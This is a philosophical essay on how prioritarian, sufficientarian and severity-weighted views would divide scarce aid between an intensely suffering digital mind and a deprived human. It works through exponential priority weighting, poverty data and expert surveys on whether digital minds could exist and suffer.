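# Priority, Sufficiency and Severity in Choosing Between Suffering Digital Minds and Deprived Humans

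## The conflict and three ways of weighing it

Distributive ethics is the study of who should get a benefit when there is not enough for everyone. Its usual examples involve humans, such as patients who need the same treatment or households that compete for public money. A newer version of the problem weighs the claims of humans against those of digital minds, which run on computer hardware and are assumed, for the sake of argument, to be able to fare well or badly. Suppose that such minds exist and that some of them suffer intensely, while some humans lack food, shelter or basic medicine. A budget that could relieve one group may leave nothing for the other.

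Digital minds may never exist. According to *digital minds a quickstart guide*, Caviola surveyed 67 experts in 2025, and most of them thought digital minds at least 50% likely by 2050. Whether such minds would matter morally is a separate question. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) holds that an AI system would very plausibly merit moral consideration if it could feel happiness and suffering and could also set and pursue its own goals, though its interests might be quite different from human ones. The conflict arises only if something like that condition holds, so the argument assumes it does.

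Little work appears to apply principles of distribution directly to digital minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), for instance, covers only human persons and leaves even animals to future research. Most conclusions about digital minds in this area are therefore extrapolated from principles philosophers wrote with people in mind.

### Strong claims from digital minds

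Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could come to have stronger claims to scarce resources than any human has. Their main concept is the "super-beneficiary", a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. The idea descends from philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains more from every sacrifice than the victims lose. Nozick used it as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might one day build something like it.

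They give several reasons. A digital mind might run thousands of times faster than a brain and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. It might feel pleasures that no human brain can produce. It might also take fewer resources to sustain. In one of their illustrations, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, or 120 months of digital life for each month of human life.

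They argue that rejecting utilitarianism does not make the problem go away, and give the example of a basic income for people whose jobs AI has taken. If digital minds that copy themselves quickly have as good a claim to it as humans do, an equal payment to everyone would fall below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead allocated the money by how much benefit it buys, most of it would go to the minds that are cheapest to support. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* contains a reasonable reply: many welfare states already pay disabled people more because they need more, and few people call that unfair, so a state could pay humans more for the same reason. But the same argument could support giving more to a digital mind in agony, since it is also in need.

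Putting the human first is harder to defend when the digital mind is suffering. Most of Shulman and Bostrom's examples concern minds that would turn resources into great happiness. If a blissful digital mind and a destitute human could each gain the same amount of well-being, many people will think that the human should come first, because the digital mind is already doing very well. Only a far larger digital gain would make them hesitate. This reasoning puts need before luxury, so it no longer singles out the human when both are in need. Whoever loses out then stays in a bad state, rather than just missing a further pleasure.

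Shulman and Bostrom call avoiding superhumanly bad lives an extremely important concern on many moral views, not only utilitarianism, and they would accept some loss to humans to reduce the risk. But in that passage they are discussing how to prevent such lives in the future, which is a different problem from dividing aid between a mind that already suffers and a person who already goes without.

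### Adding up, and three departures from it

The natural baseline is the utilitarian method of adding up each party's gains and choosing the option with the largest total. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit uses a case from Thomas Nagel to show what this leaves out. A parent has one healthy child and one child with a painful disability. Moving to the city would give the second child access to treatment, and moving to the suburbs would let the first child flourish. Parfit puts the well-being of the first child at 20 and the second at 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. A utilitarian would choose the suburb because its total is 34, against 30 for the city. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the second child, even though that child would gain only 1 from the city and the first would gain 5 from the suburb.

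Parfit's own explanation of that urgency is the priority view, or prioritarianism: a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compares it with a familiar fact about money. An extra pound usually does less for a rich person than for a poor one, and a utilitarian can say so. A prioritarian adds that an extra unit of well-being, once someone has it, also matters less morally if that person was already doing well. Priority in this sense is a matter of degree. A large enough benefit to a better-off person can still win, and Parfit thinks that only judgement can settle how large is large enough. (Prioritarians who want more precision express the extra weight as a mathematical function of the recipient's well-being.)

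Prioritarianism is distinct from egalitarianism, though the two are easily confused. An egalitarian, in Parfit's sense, thinks it bad in itself that some are worse off than others, whereas a prioritarian considers only how badly off each one is in absolute terms. Parfit compares the worse-off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Egalitarianism also faces what he calls the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that reduces the better-off to the level of the worst-off, and helps no one, must be an improvement in at least one respect, while a prioritarian sees no improvement in it. Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, cautions that this holds only for a carefully stated version of the view, in which each further unit of well-being counts for a little less than the one before.

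The distinction between egalitarian and priority views matters in practice for digital minds, though Parfit did not discuss them. Some egalitarians care about gaps only within a single community, so they would first have to decide whether a digital mind belongs to the same community as a hungry human. Prioritarians can skip that step. Parfit points out that their concern naturally extends to everyone, since the urgency of helping someone depends on that individual's own level of well-being and not on any relation to others. The structure of the priority view therefore does not exclude a digital mind, provided it has a level of well-being at all.

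The sufficiency view, or sufficientarianism, holds that what matters is that each person has enough. Harry Frankfurt, who rejected economic equality as a moral ideal, argued this about money. If everyone had enough, he held, it would be of no moral consequence that some had more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version for well-being. It first compares outcomes by counting everybody's well-being only up to a threshold, with extra weight for those furthest below it. Well-being above the threshold counts only to break a tie. Any gain below the threshold, however small, therefore takes precedence over any gain above it, which is a much stricter rule than Parfit's. A being's shortfall is how far its well-being falls below the threshold. How the rule treats a human and a digital mind depends heavily on where the threshold is set and on whether both kinds of being share the same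 one.

On the third approach, the severity-weighted view, relief matters more the worse the suffering or condition it relieves, whatever the rest of the sufferer's life is like. Parfit describes a similar view. He imagines a choice between two public programmes, one that treats a painful illness that occasionally strikes the rich and one that provides sports grounds and seaside holidays for the poor. The treatment brings so little relief that everyone involved would rather have the holiday. Someone who still thinks the relief of suffering should come first would give smaller benefits to people who are better off overall. Parfit does not find this absurd, but he thinks it so unlike the priority view that he leaves it out of his discussion.

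The severity-weighted view matters here because a digital mind could resemble Parfit's rich patient, suffering terribly in an otherwise enviable existence. The view leaves open what counts as severe. Parfit's examples of urgent needs include disability as well as pain. If severity covers unmet needs in general, a human without food also has a claim under this view, but if it covers only felt suffering, that claim depends on how bad the hunger feels.

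Priority and severity can also be combined in one formula. *Eigenism* (2026), a proposal for an ethics that covers humans and AIs together, includes a prioritarian variant that gives deep suffering very heavy weight, because the value of a life drops sharply as well-being becomes more negative. The same variant gives almost no extra priority to a redundant digital clone, because the clone is replaceable. This limit could cancel much of the extra weight that a digital mind's suffering would otherwise receive, so accepting extra weight for the worse off does not by itself settle the matter in favour of digital sufferers.

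### The standard case

We can compare the three views using one numerical example. Well-being is measured per subjective year, meaning a year as the being experiences it. Zero is neutral, negative numbers are bad for the being, and 100 is a very good human year.

| | Level without help | Level with help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human without secure subsistence | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Digital mind in intense suffering | -50 | -30 | 20 |

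The help lasts for a year, costs the same either way, and can go to only one of the two. If the human gets it, the human rises to 30 and the digital mind stays at -50. If the digital mind gets it, it rises to -30, still far below the human, who stays at 10. The total is -20 in both cases, so a utilitarian is indifferent, and any preference must come from some further principle. An egalitarian would help the digital mind, since that narrows the gap from 60 to 40, while helping the human widens it to 80. A prioritarian also leans towards the digital mind, because -50 is lower than 10. The egalitarian and prioritarian verdicts are inferences from the definitions and the numbers.

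These numbers are stipulated rather than measured, and a real human without secure subsistence could be well above or below 10. Parfit warns that his own figures suggest a precision that does not exist. But he insists that each unit is a roughly equal benefit wherever it falls on the scale, and the standard case assumes the same. The rise from -50 to -30 is as large a gain for the digital mind as the rise from 10 to 30 is for the human. Without this assumption, it would make no sense to ask whether the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. The units do not represent money or computing power, which could do very different amounts of good for different recipients.

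The comparison uses a subjective year so that the speed of digital minds doesn't affect it. If a digital mind lived through a thousand years of agony in one calendar year, and the same money could relieve all of it, the digital side would gain a thousand times as much, and a utilitarian would have an easy decision. Costs are set equal so that digital minds aren't favored for being cheaper to help. Digital minds may well have both advantages, but either one would decide the case before priority, sufficiency or severity was considered.

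Two further assumptions hold until a later argument relaxes them. The first is that both beings already exist. Many philosophers deny that there is any duty to create happy beings, and a choice about which minds to create would raise that dispute. Shulman and Bostrom note that this complication doesn't arise once the beings exist. The second assumption is that only resources can help. In practice, an operator might be able to pause a suffering program or edit out the source of its distress with almost no resources, and then there would be no conflict to resolve.

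Neither option violates a right. No one has a prior claim to the money, and neither party deserves it more. Parfit also sets aside entitlement and desert. Doing so is a large simplification, because on many non-utilitarian theories it would be wrong to take people's possessions and give them to whoever would benefit most.

The two beings also have equal moral status, meaning that interests of the same size count equally whichever being has them. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with higher than human status a "super-patient", and they regard that possibility as more controversial than the super-beneficiary. Finally, the digital mind's suffering is certain, whereas a choice involving any actual AI system would have to account for doubt about whether it feels anything.

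### One mind and many minds

Whether a single digital mind can have a stronger claim than a single human is a separate question from whether many digital minds together can outweigh a human when none of them would alone. The second question depends on aggregation, which means adding up different individuals' claims so that many smaller ones can outweigh a larger one. Utilitarians aggregate without limit, but many people who think one being in agony should come before one hungry person would still refuse to let a million mild discomforts outweigh that person's hunger.

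*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* includes the complaint that Shulman and Bostrom blur the distinction between how many digital minds there are and how efficiently each one turns resources into well-being. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual being, yet the first route to super-beneficiaries on their list is rapid copying. Copying increases the number of digital minds, and so their combined claims, but it does not make any one of them better at turning resources into well-being. The complaint seems right about copying, though the critic allows that the problem may only be a misplaced subsection. It has less force against the cost-of-living argument, where each digital mind does need less, and numbers matter only because a fixed budget can then support more of them. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin keep the two issues separate. They cite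 the population explosion that easy copying could bring, and then discuss how a single digital mind might have a wider welfare range than a human, meaning a greater span between the worst and best well-being it can realistically have.

The standard case has one being on each side, so it bears only on the first question. A prioritarian who would help the digital mind in this case is comparing a digital mind at -50 with a human at 10, and does not have to add up claims across individuals.

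## How badly off each side can be

In the standard case, the human has a welfare level of 10 and the digital mind has a level of -50. A rule that favours the worse off can only be applied as reliably as these levels can be estimated, and the evidence is much better for humans than for digital minds. Governments and aid agencies know a lot about what poor people lack, though less about how good or bad their lives are. Researchers still disagree about whether digital minds can suffer at all.

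### What deprived humans lack

The World Bank (2026) counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. About 824 million people, or 10.1% of the world's population, were below that line in 2024, the latest year with enough survey data. The Bank expects the share to be 9.8% in 2026, or 811 million people according to its *Poverty* page. The Bank revises these estimates, and its March figure was 22.5 million higher. Most of the change came from a new household survey in South Asia.

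People below the $3-a-day poverty line are, on average, far below it. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* puts their average consumption at $1.95 a day, against $22 for the average person worldwide, and notes that their average has fallen over the past decade. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, associates living on less than $3 a day with unmet basic needs such as food and shelter. Food prices help explain why. WHO's *UN report* (2026), a summary of the United Nations' annual study of hunger, gives the average cost of a healthy diet in 2021 as $3.44 a day in price-adjusted dollars, which is more than $3 even before rent, fuel or medicine. By 2025 the cost had risen to $4.28, and 2.69 billion people could not afford it.

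The same UN study estimates that 645 million people were chronically hungry in 2025, meaning that their usual diet provided too little energy for a normal, active life. A separate measure, acute hunger, covers food crises severe enough to threaten lives or livelihoods. Down To Earth's *More than 266 million people face acute food insecurity, conflict main driver* (2026) reports that 266 million people in 47 countries faced acute hunger in 2025. The two groups overlap, so the figures should not be added together. The acute total looks stable partly because monitors assessed fewer countries than the year before.

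The 266 million were also in very different conditions. About 39 million were in the second-worst category, "emergency", and 1.4 million were in the worst, "catastrophe". Households in catastrophe have an extreme lack of food even after trying every way of coping, and starvation, destitution and death are evident.

Hunger does much of its damage together with disease. Action Against Hunger's *Acute Hunger Has Doubled Worldwide in Last Decade as Aid Falls* (2026) reports that 7.82 million children under five in the ten countries with the largest food crises had the most severe form of acute malnutrition, which can kill. In Sudan more than 60% of water treatment plants are out of service. In South Sudan many women and children walk four to eight hours to reach health and nutrition services. An infection that a clinic could cure cheaply may go untreated, and a child already weakened by hunger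 is more likely to die of it.

A scale of well-being per year is a poor measure of the harm of early death. A child who dies at three loses decades of life, but those years don't get negative scores, because nobody lives through them. The standard case leaves this loss out, since the human rises from 10 to 30 for a year and would have survived the year either way. If the help also prevented a death, the human would probably gain far more than 20, and the two benefits would no longer be equal.

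### Whether very poor lives are above neutral

None of these figures measures well-being itself, so researchers usually estimate it by asking people about their lives. In one common survey question, respondents place themselves on a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best possible life and 0 the worst. People in very poor countries tend to choose lower steps than people in rich ones.

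But a low step doesn't show that a life is bad for the person living it. Zero on the ladder is the worst possible life, while zero in the standard case is the neutral point, and the ladder has no mark for neutral. Suppose a woman who lives on $2 a day chooses step 3. Suppose also that the steps are evenly spaced and that step 10 matches 100 in the standard case. If neutral is at step 2, each step is worth 12.5 and she is at 12.5, close to the human in the standard case. If neutral is at step 5, each step is worth 20 and she is at -40, close to the digital mind. Her answer is the same in both cases. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

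Researchers can try to find the neutral point by asking people where on the ladder a life stops being worth living, or whether they would rather have slept through yesterday than lived it. These questions help, but the comparisons are strange and the answers may depend on the wording. Wanting to stay alive doesn't show that a person's life is above the neutral point either, because they may carry on through bad years for their children's sake or out of fear of dying.

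People who have always been poor may adapt by expecting little, and so say that they are fairly satisfied. If well-being consists only in how a life feels, and they really do feel fine, their answer should count in full. If it also includes health, education or some control over one's life, their answer leaves out much of what they lack. How badly off a deprived human is therefore depends partly on a theory of well-being, and more surveys would not change that.

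Surveys also miss some of the people who matter most here, because they usually question adults and interviewers can't easily reach people in a famine. The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026) reports a United Nations count of 1.2 billion people in "acute" poverty, which is measured by the lack of things like adequate housing, sanitation and schooling. More than half of them are children, many too young to answer survey questions.

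A level of 10 therefore seems a reasonable guess for an adult who is poor and insecure but not starving. It is much less plausible for someone in a food catastrophe, whose level for the year could be far below zero.

### How digital suffering could become extreme

Work on digital minds, including that of Mogensen and colleagues, describes three ways their suffering could exceed anything in human experience: there could be very many of them, they could run very fast, or they could suffer in ways that no animal can. Only the last would push a single mind's level below the human minimum, so the differences matter a great deal to a rule about the worse off.

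Rapid copying could produce a large population of digital minds if developers have reasons to build conscious systems. Mogensen and colleagues are unsure that they will, because the designs that produce consciousness might have little commercial value. The argument also depends on each copy being a separate sufferer and faring badly. Even then, a billion digital minds at -5 would have a combined well-being of -5 billion, but each would be better off than a single person at -20.

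A faster digital mind can suffer more in each calendar year because it fits more experience into that year. This assumes that experience speeds up along with the hardware, and that faster hardware produces a faster mind in practice. A brain does an enormous amount of work in parallel, and a computer might need so many operations to reproduce one moment of thought that the resulting mind would run no faster than a human one. Speed also doesn't make suffering more intense, since a fast mind in constant distress at -50 lives through more subjective years but is still at -50 in each of them.

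Natural selection has produced only a small fraction of the minds that could exist, and it would be a coincidence if that fraction included the worst experiences possible. This seems a good argument that digital minds could suffer in worse ways than any present animal, and Mogensen and colleagues accept that such minds could have deeper or more intense feelings. But it is a weak argument that anyone will build a mind capable of such suffering. Mogensen and colleagues also raise the possibility of digital minds that are conscious but feel nothing pleasant or unpleasant. Without some idea of which designs lead to which feelings, we can't say which kind engineers are more likely to build.

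A single system could also combine speed and depth. It would then be a negative counterpart to Nozick's utility monster, a being whose suffering outweighed everyone else's even if it existed only briefly.

The standard case assumes that a digital mind can suffer, and that it can suffer about as badly as a human can. The first assumption is more doubtful. The second requires only a level of -50, which is half as far below neutral as a very good human year is above it, and some people with severe untreated pain probably have years that bad.

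### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) presents the full results of Caviola's 2025 expert survey, which ran in February and March. Respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. Respondents gave probabilities and explained their reasoning. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and told respondents to consider only those whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly as great as a typical human's.

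The median respondent thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle. The median probability that one would exist was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad recruited through research groups and professional networks close to the subject, and they warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important are probably overrepresented. People who think the whole topic is confused have little reason to complete a long survey about it.

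Respondents disagreed about whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall, but leaned slightly towards positive. The optimists expected developers to design minds that fare well, or expected the minds to modify themselves. The pessimists pointed to neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. Most respondents thought only a small share of digital welfare would arise before deployment, but some thought intense suffering in training could dominate. One reason to take this minority view seriously, given by Mogensen and colleagues, is that training uses so much computation that it might largely determine how well digital minds fare.

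The median respondent expected digital minds to have the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. This forecast is about capacity rather than well-being, so such a population could be very happy or very miserable. Most respondents also doubted that minds with more than a thousand times the human capacity would contribute much to total welfare within ten years. That is mild evidence against extreme individual suffering in the near term, though a handful of such minds could still be in a terrible state while adding little to the total. For all these welfare questions, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, so we can infer little from the answers about slower timelines.

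The 20% figure for 2030 also covers digital minds that fare well. The chance that a mind like the one in the standard case will exist by then is therefore at most 20% on the respondents' own estimates, and presumably much lower.

### Distress in current systems

Mogensen and colleagues considered it unlikely that the AI systems they knew were conscious. They cite a 2023 report by philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers that found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing systems. They also cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested that the probability of consciousness was roughly 5–10% for the language models of that time and at least 25% for systems within a decade. AI has changed a great deal since then, so these judgements may not apply to the models of 2026.

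Suffering is harder to detect than consciousness. The 2023 report assessed AI systems for features that scientific theories link to consciousness, such as particular ways of sharing information between parts. Mogensen and colleagues point out that few theories of what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant are precise enough to be used this way. Most of what scientists know about pain concerns the anatomy of animal brains, which software doesn't have. A researcher could become fairly confident that an AI system was conscious and still have no idea whether its experiences were pleasant or unpleasant.

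Caviola and Saad report that by 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had started to assess its models' welfare and publish the results. They knew of no other leading AI company that had publicly acknowledged that current AI development might lead to digital minds. A welfare assessment can record behaviour, such as which tasks a model avoids, what it chooses when given options, and whether it uses the language of distress. To treat this behaviour as evidence of suffering, we would need an account of how it relates to feeling, which we lack.

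We can't reliably tell how badly off an AI system is by asking it. When a person says that something hurts, we have good reason to believe them, because they have a nervous system like ours and we know what leads us to say such things. But a language model learns to write from an enormous amount of human text, much of it about pain, fear and grief, so it could produce a moving description of agony whether or not it felt anything. Developers then train it further on how to respond, including to questions about itself, so a denial of suffering is no more trustworthy than a complaint.

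Respondents in Caviola and Saad's survey expected a minority of systems without experience to systematically claim to have it, and a minority of genuine digital minds to systematically deny it. In very large populations, even a small minority could produce a huge number of misleading reports. Self-reports from poor people are also imperfect, as the ladder question shows, but the doubt there is about how good or bad a life is, whereas an AI system's report may not describe any experience at all.

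### Putting both on one scale

Even if researchers established that a particular digital mind was suffering, it would still be difficult to compare its suffering with a human's hunger, because no accepted measure puts the two on one scale. People who have experienced both extreme hunger and severe pain can say which was worse and how long they would endure one to avoid the other, but nobody can make the same comparison between human hunger and digital suffering, because nobody has been both a human and a digital mind.

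How much this matters depends on whether each being's life is above or below neutral. If we know that the human's is above and the digital mind's is below, a shared zero is enough to conclude that the digital mind is worse off, even if we don't know how far below neutral it is. If both are below neutral, we also need a shared unit to tell which is lower. We always need a shared unit to compare the sizes of the benefits.

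The comparison would be easiest for a digital mind that closely copied a human brain. Chalmers argues, in a thought experiment known as "dancing qualia", that such a copy would feel what the original feels. He imagines replacing a person's neurons a few at a time with chips that do the same job. If the person's experience ended up very different, it would have to change noticeably between two neighbouring stages. Engineers could then switch back and forth between those stages, and the experience would flip each time, say from red to green. But the chips do everything the neurons did, so the person would still say that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that anyone could miss such a change, and concludes that the experience stays the same throughout. If he is right, a faithful digital copy of a starving person's brain would suffer as that person does, and their suffering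 could be compared on the same scale.

The argument doesn't apply to systems built in other ways, because a human brain can't be turned into one of them through small replacements that preserve its workings. Caviola and Saad's respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems. If they are right, the first digital minds with a claim to help will probably also be the hardest to compare with humans.

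The standard case stipulates the digital mind's suffering and the scale it shares with the human. The human in this case is poor rather than starving, and changing that alone can reverse which of the two is worse off. If a person in a famine is at -70, they are worse off than the digital mind.

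## How the priority view weighs a benefit

Priority is a matter of degree, so a prioritarian who compares the human and the digital mind in the standard case has to say how much more 20 points count at -50 than at 10, not just which of the two is worse off. This requires a formula, and the best-known formulas don't work for beings below neutral.

### Transforming well-being before adding it up

A utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being, while a prioritarian first passes each being's well-being through a function, usually written *g*, and then adds up the results. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, *g* must be strictly increasing, so that every gain counts for something, and strictly concave, so that the same gain counts for less at a higher level of well-being. The square root has both properties for positive numbers. Raising someone from 4 to 9 increases the square root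 by 1, and so does raising someone from 9 to 16, so a five-point gain at the lower level counts for as much as a seven-point gain at the higher one.

The priority weight at any level is the slope of the curve at that level. The weight falls a little with each point gained, so a prioritarian can't value a gain by multiplying its size by the weight at the starting level. Weber shows that this shortcut can lead, through a series of apparent improvements, to an outcome that is worse for some people and better for nobody. The correct value is *g* after the gain minus *g* before it.

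Three conditions, together with some more basic assumptions, single out this kind of formula. Moving a point of well-being without loss from the human to the much worse-off digital mind must be an improvement (Pigou-Dalton). Beings whom the choice doesn't affect must make no difference to it (Separability), so we can decide without surveying every other digital mind. And if one outcome is better than another, it must remain better after sufficiently small changes in anyone's well-being (Continuity). Utilitarians accept Separability and Continuity but reject Pigou-Dalton, because the transfer leaves total well-being unchanged.

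### Why the usual formulas fail below neutral

Infinitely many functions meet these conditions. Matthew Adler, a legal scholar who has helped turn the priority view into a tool for public policy, favours the Atkinson family. Its priority weight at level *w* is *w* raised to the power −γ, where γ is a positive number that sets the strength of priority. If γ is 1/2, *g* is twice the square root of *w*, and if γ is 1, *g* is the natural logarithm of *w*. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, note that this form needs a ratio scale for well-being, which has a meaningful zero, so that it makes sense to call one person twice as well off as another.

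It also works only if everyone is at zero or above. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, a review of Adler's *Measuring Social Welfare*, points out that Adler concedes this in a footnote. The digital mind's level of -50 has no real square root or logarithm. One undefined term makes the whole sum undefined, so if even one being were below neutral, the formula could not rank any options, including those that leave that being unchanged.

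Some values of γ do give answers for negative numbers, but the answers are perverse. If γ is 3, the score falls as a being rises from -50 to -30, so relieving the digital mind counts as a loss. If γ is 2/3, *g* is three times the cube root, which below zero gives less weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is. In the standard case, the human's gain is then 2.9 and the digital mind's is 1.7. This favors the better-off being only because of the shape of the cube root function, which isn't a moral reason. Nebel identifies the fault in both versions, and the figures here apply it to the standard case.

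One possible repair is to move the zero down to the worst possible life, so that nobody has a negative number. But Nebel doubts that there is a worst possible life, since for any terrible life there could apparently be another with much more suffering. Digital minds make this doubt harder to dismiss. Under this repair, an actual sufferer would also get less priority if engineers could in theory create worse suffering, even if nobody is experiencing it. With the square root and a zero at -50, the digital mind's gain counts 3.7 times as much as the human's. If the zero moves to -1,000 because some conceivable digital mind could fall that low, the ratio drops to 1.03.

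It is no better to reset the zero for each choice to the lowest level anyone would have under any option. Nebel imagines that Ann and Bob are equally miserable and that we can either raise both by 1 or raise Bob alone by 3. Under the square-root formula, helping both is better. But if we add a third option that makes each of them 100 points worse off, the zero moves down and the same formula ranks helping Bob alone higher. Nebel concludes that prioritarians must give up the Atkinson family, and this seems right for any problem that includes suffering digital minds.

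### The exponential form

The main alternative is the Kolm-Pollak form, named after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak. Its priority weight at level *u* is e^(-bu), where e is about 2.718 and *b* is a positive number that sets the strength of priority. The weight is 1 at neutral, more than 1 below it and less than 1 above it. The function is *g*(*u*) = (1 - e^(-bu))/b, which is defined at every level, however low. A rise from *u* to *v* counts for (e^(-bu) - e^(-bv))/b.

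Suppose that *b* is 0.02. For the human's rise from 10 to 30, e^(-0.2) is 0.819 and e^(-0.6) is 0.549. The difference is 0.270, and dividing by 0.02 gives 13.5. For the digital mind's rise from -50 to -30, e^1 is 2.718 and e^0.6 is 1.822, and the same steps give 44.8. A utilitarian would count each gain as 20. The prioritarian counts the digital mind's gain 3.3 times as much as the human's, and the ratio changes quickly with *b*:

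| Strength of priority (*b*) | Human's gain | Digital mind's gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.4 | 29.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.02 | 13.5 | 44.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | 154.0 | 20 |

When the two gains are equal, the ratio depends only on *b* and the 60-point gap between the beings. Moving everyone up or down the scale by the same amount doesn't change the ratio. This helps because it is hard to say where on a survey ladder a human life becomes neutral. The calculation still requires the size of the gap, in units that mean the same for both beings.

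The value of *b* also depends on the unit of well-being. If a very good human year were 1,000 units rather than 100, the same degree of priority would need a *b* of 0.002 instead of 0.02. This is an ordinary unit conversion, like converting a speed limit from miles to kilometres. Nebel defends treating well-being in this way, as a quantity with a unit.

The formula contains no term for the kind of being that gains. If the human is starving and also at -50, both gains count 44.8 and the digital mind no longer has priority. If the human is in a famine at -70, a rise of 20 counts 66.8, about 1.5 times as much as the digital mind's gain, so the human comes first. Animal Ethics, an organisation that opposes discrimination against animals, similarly argues that prioritarians should generally help animals before humans because most animals are worse off. It accepts that the opposite would follow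 if humans were worse off. It also holds that animals would still come first if the same resources could do more good for humans. But if priority is a matter of degree, a large enough benefit to humans would outweigh the animals' priority.

### How large a human gain would be enough

If *b* is 0.01, raising the human by about 40 points, from 10 to 50, counts for as much as raising the digital mind by 20. If *b* is 0.02, no gain to that one human is large enough to match the digital mind's. The weights shrink so fast that *g* can never exceed 1/*b*, which is 50 here. All the points above 10, however many there are, therefore add up to only 40.9, which is less than the digital mind's 44.8. In the standard case, matching the digital mind's gain becomes impossible when *b* reaches about 0.019.

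Lumer (2005), in *Prioritarian Welfare Functions*, holds that even under the priority view, the better-off must eventually come first if they gain enough more or are numerous enough. Under the exponential form, large enough numbers do put them first. If *b* is 0.02, raising four humans from 10 to 30 counts for 54, which is more than the 44.8 for the benefit to the worse-off. But the exponential form can also imply that no gain to a single human, however large, would be enough.

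For humans, the bound makes little practical difference. Raising the human from 10 to 100, a very good year, counts 34.2, and all further gains together add less than 7. The bound matters more, and seems to be an advantage, when the better-off being is a super-beneficiary, whose well-being might reach the thousands. With the same *b*, raising a starving human from -50 to -30 counts for more than any amount of extra bliss for one digital mind already at 10. The view therefore would not give the starving human's food to one of Nozick's utility monsters, however much it enjoyed the food, although it would give the food to a large enough group of them.

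Prioritarians who dislike the bound can remove it by adding a small constant to the weight. If the weight is e^(-bu) + 0.1, each further point adds at least 0.1, so the value of a gain can grow without limit. With *b* at 0.02, a human gain of about 107 would then match the digital mind's gain of 20. But the ratio would no longer depend only on the gap, so the position of zero would matter again. Atkinson functions with γ above 1 also have an upper bound, so the bound seems a weak objection to the exponential form. It seems a better reason to be cautious about large values of *b*.

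### How strong the priority should be

To find their own *b*, someone can ask how large a gain to the human at 10 would matter as much as a gain of 20 to the digital mind at -50. An answer of 40 implies a *b* of about 0.01, while an answer of 25 implies about 0.0036. Researchers could put the same question to a large sample of people, but there appear to be few measurements of priority weights for well-being itself, especially for levels below neutral.

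Economists more often ask about money, for example how much of a transfer from rich to poor could leak away before it stopped being worthwhile. But the answers also reflect the fact that a pound usually does more good for a poor person, so a survey that didn't separate this from priority would overstate *b*. (Health economists also study how much weight people give to severe illness, but an ill person may be well off in other ways.)

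Figures from a thought experiment are no substitute for measurements. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) reuses his lecture's figures for Nagel's two children, where the disabled child would gain 1 from the city and the healthy child 5 from the suburb. With the exponential form, preferring the city requires a *b* of more than about 0.125. If Parfit's units were the same as those of the standard case, the digital mind's gain would then count about 1,800 times as much as the human's. Hardly anyone who sympathises with Nagel means to endorse that weighting, and Parfit did not intend his figures for this use.

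Lumer favours exponential functions because they fit prioritarian intuitions best, and he uses some empirical findings to set their strength. He also proposes a psychological foundation for them. We feel more sympathy for people the worse off they are, and he argues that following the priority view would make the best of those feelings. This foundation is doubtful for digital minds, which Lumer does not discuss. A program with a friendly voice and an expressive face could attract far more sympathy than a silent one in much greater distress, so our feelings would be a poor guide to the weight each deserves.

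### Absolute priority and bottomless misery

As *b* grows, the exponential form comes closer to giving the worst off absolute priority. The simplest rule of that kind is maximin, which selects the option in which the worst-off being is as well off as possible. Leximin adds a way to break ties. If the worst off are equally well off under both options, it compares the second worst off, and so on. Lumer notes that Rawls, the philosopher who made maximin famous, applied it to income and social position rather than to well-being.

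Suppose the standard case also includes a famine victim at -70 whom the money can't reach. Under maximin it no longer matters who gets the money, because the worst-off being is at -70 either way. Under leximin the digital mind gets the money, because it is the next worst off. This would be so even if the digital mind gained only a hundredth of a point and the same money could instead raise a million humans from 10 to 100.

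The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a medical example to show how extreme leximin is. Darsh and a group of other people all have the same serious chronic illness, but Darsh also gets occasional headaches. A pill can either stop his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone in the group of the illness. Leximin requires us to treat the headaches, even if the group contains thousands of people. Lumer calls the rule hard-hearted as well as inefficient, because it ignores people who may be almost as badly off.

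A digital mind could make the problem worse if it were so badly off and so hard to help that each further payment relieved its suffering only slightly and left it the worst-off being in the world. Leximin would then require spending the entire budget on it for as long as the money helped at all. This is a powerful objection to absolute priority.

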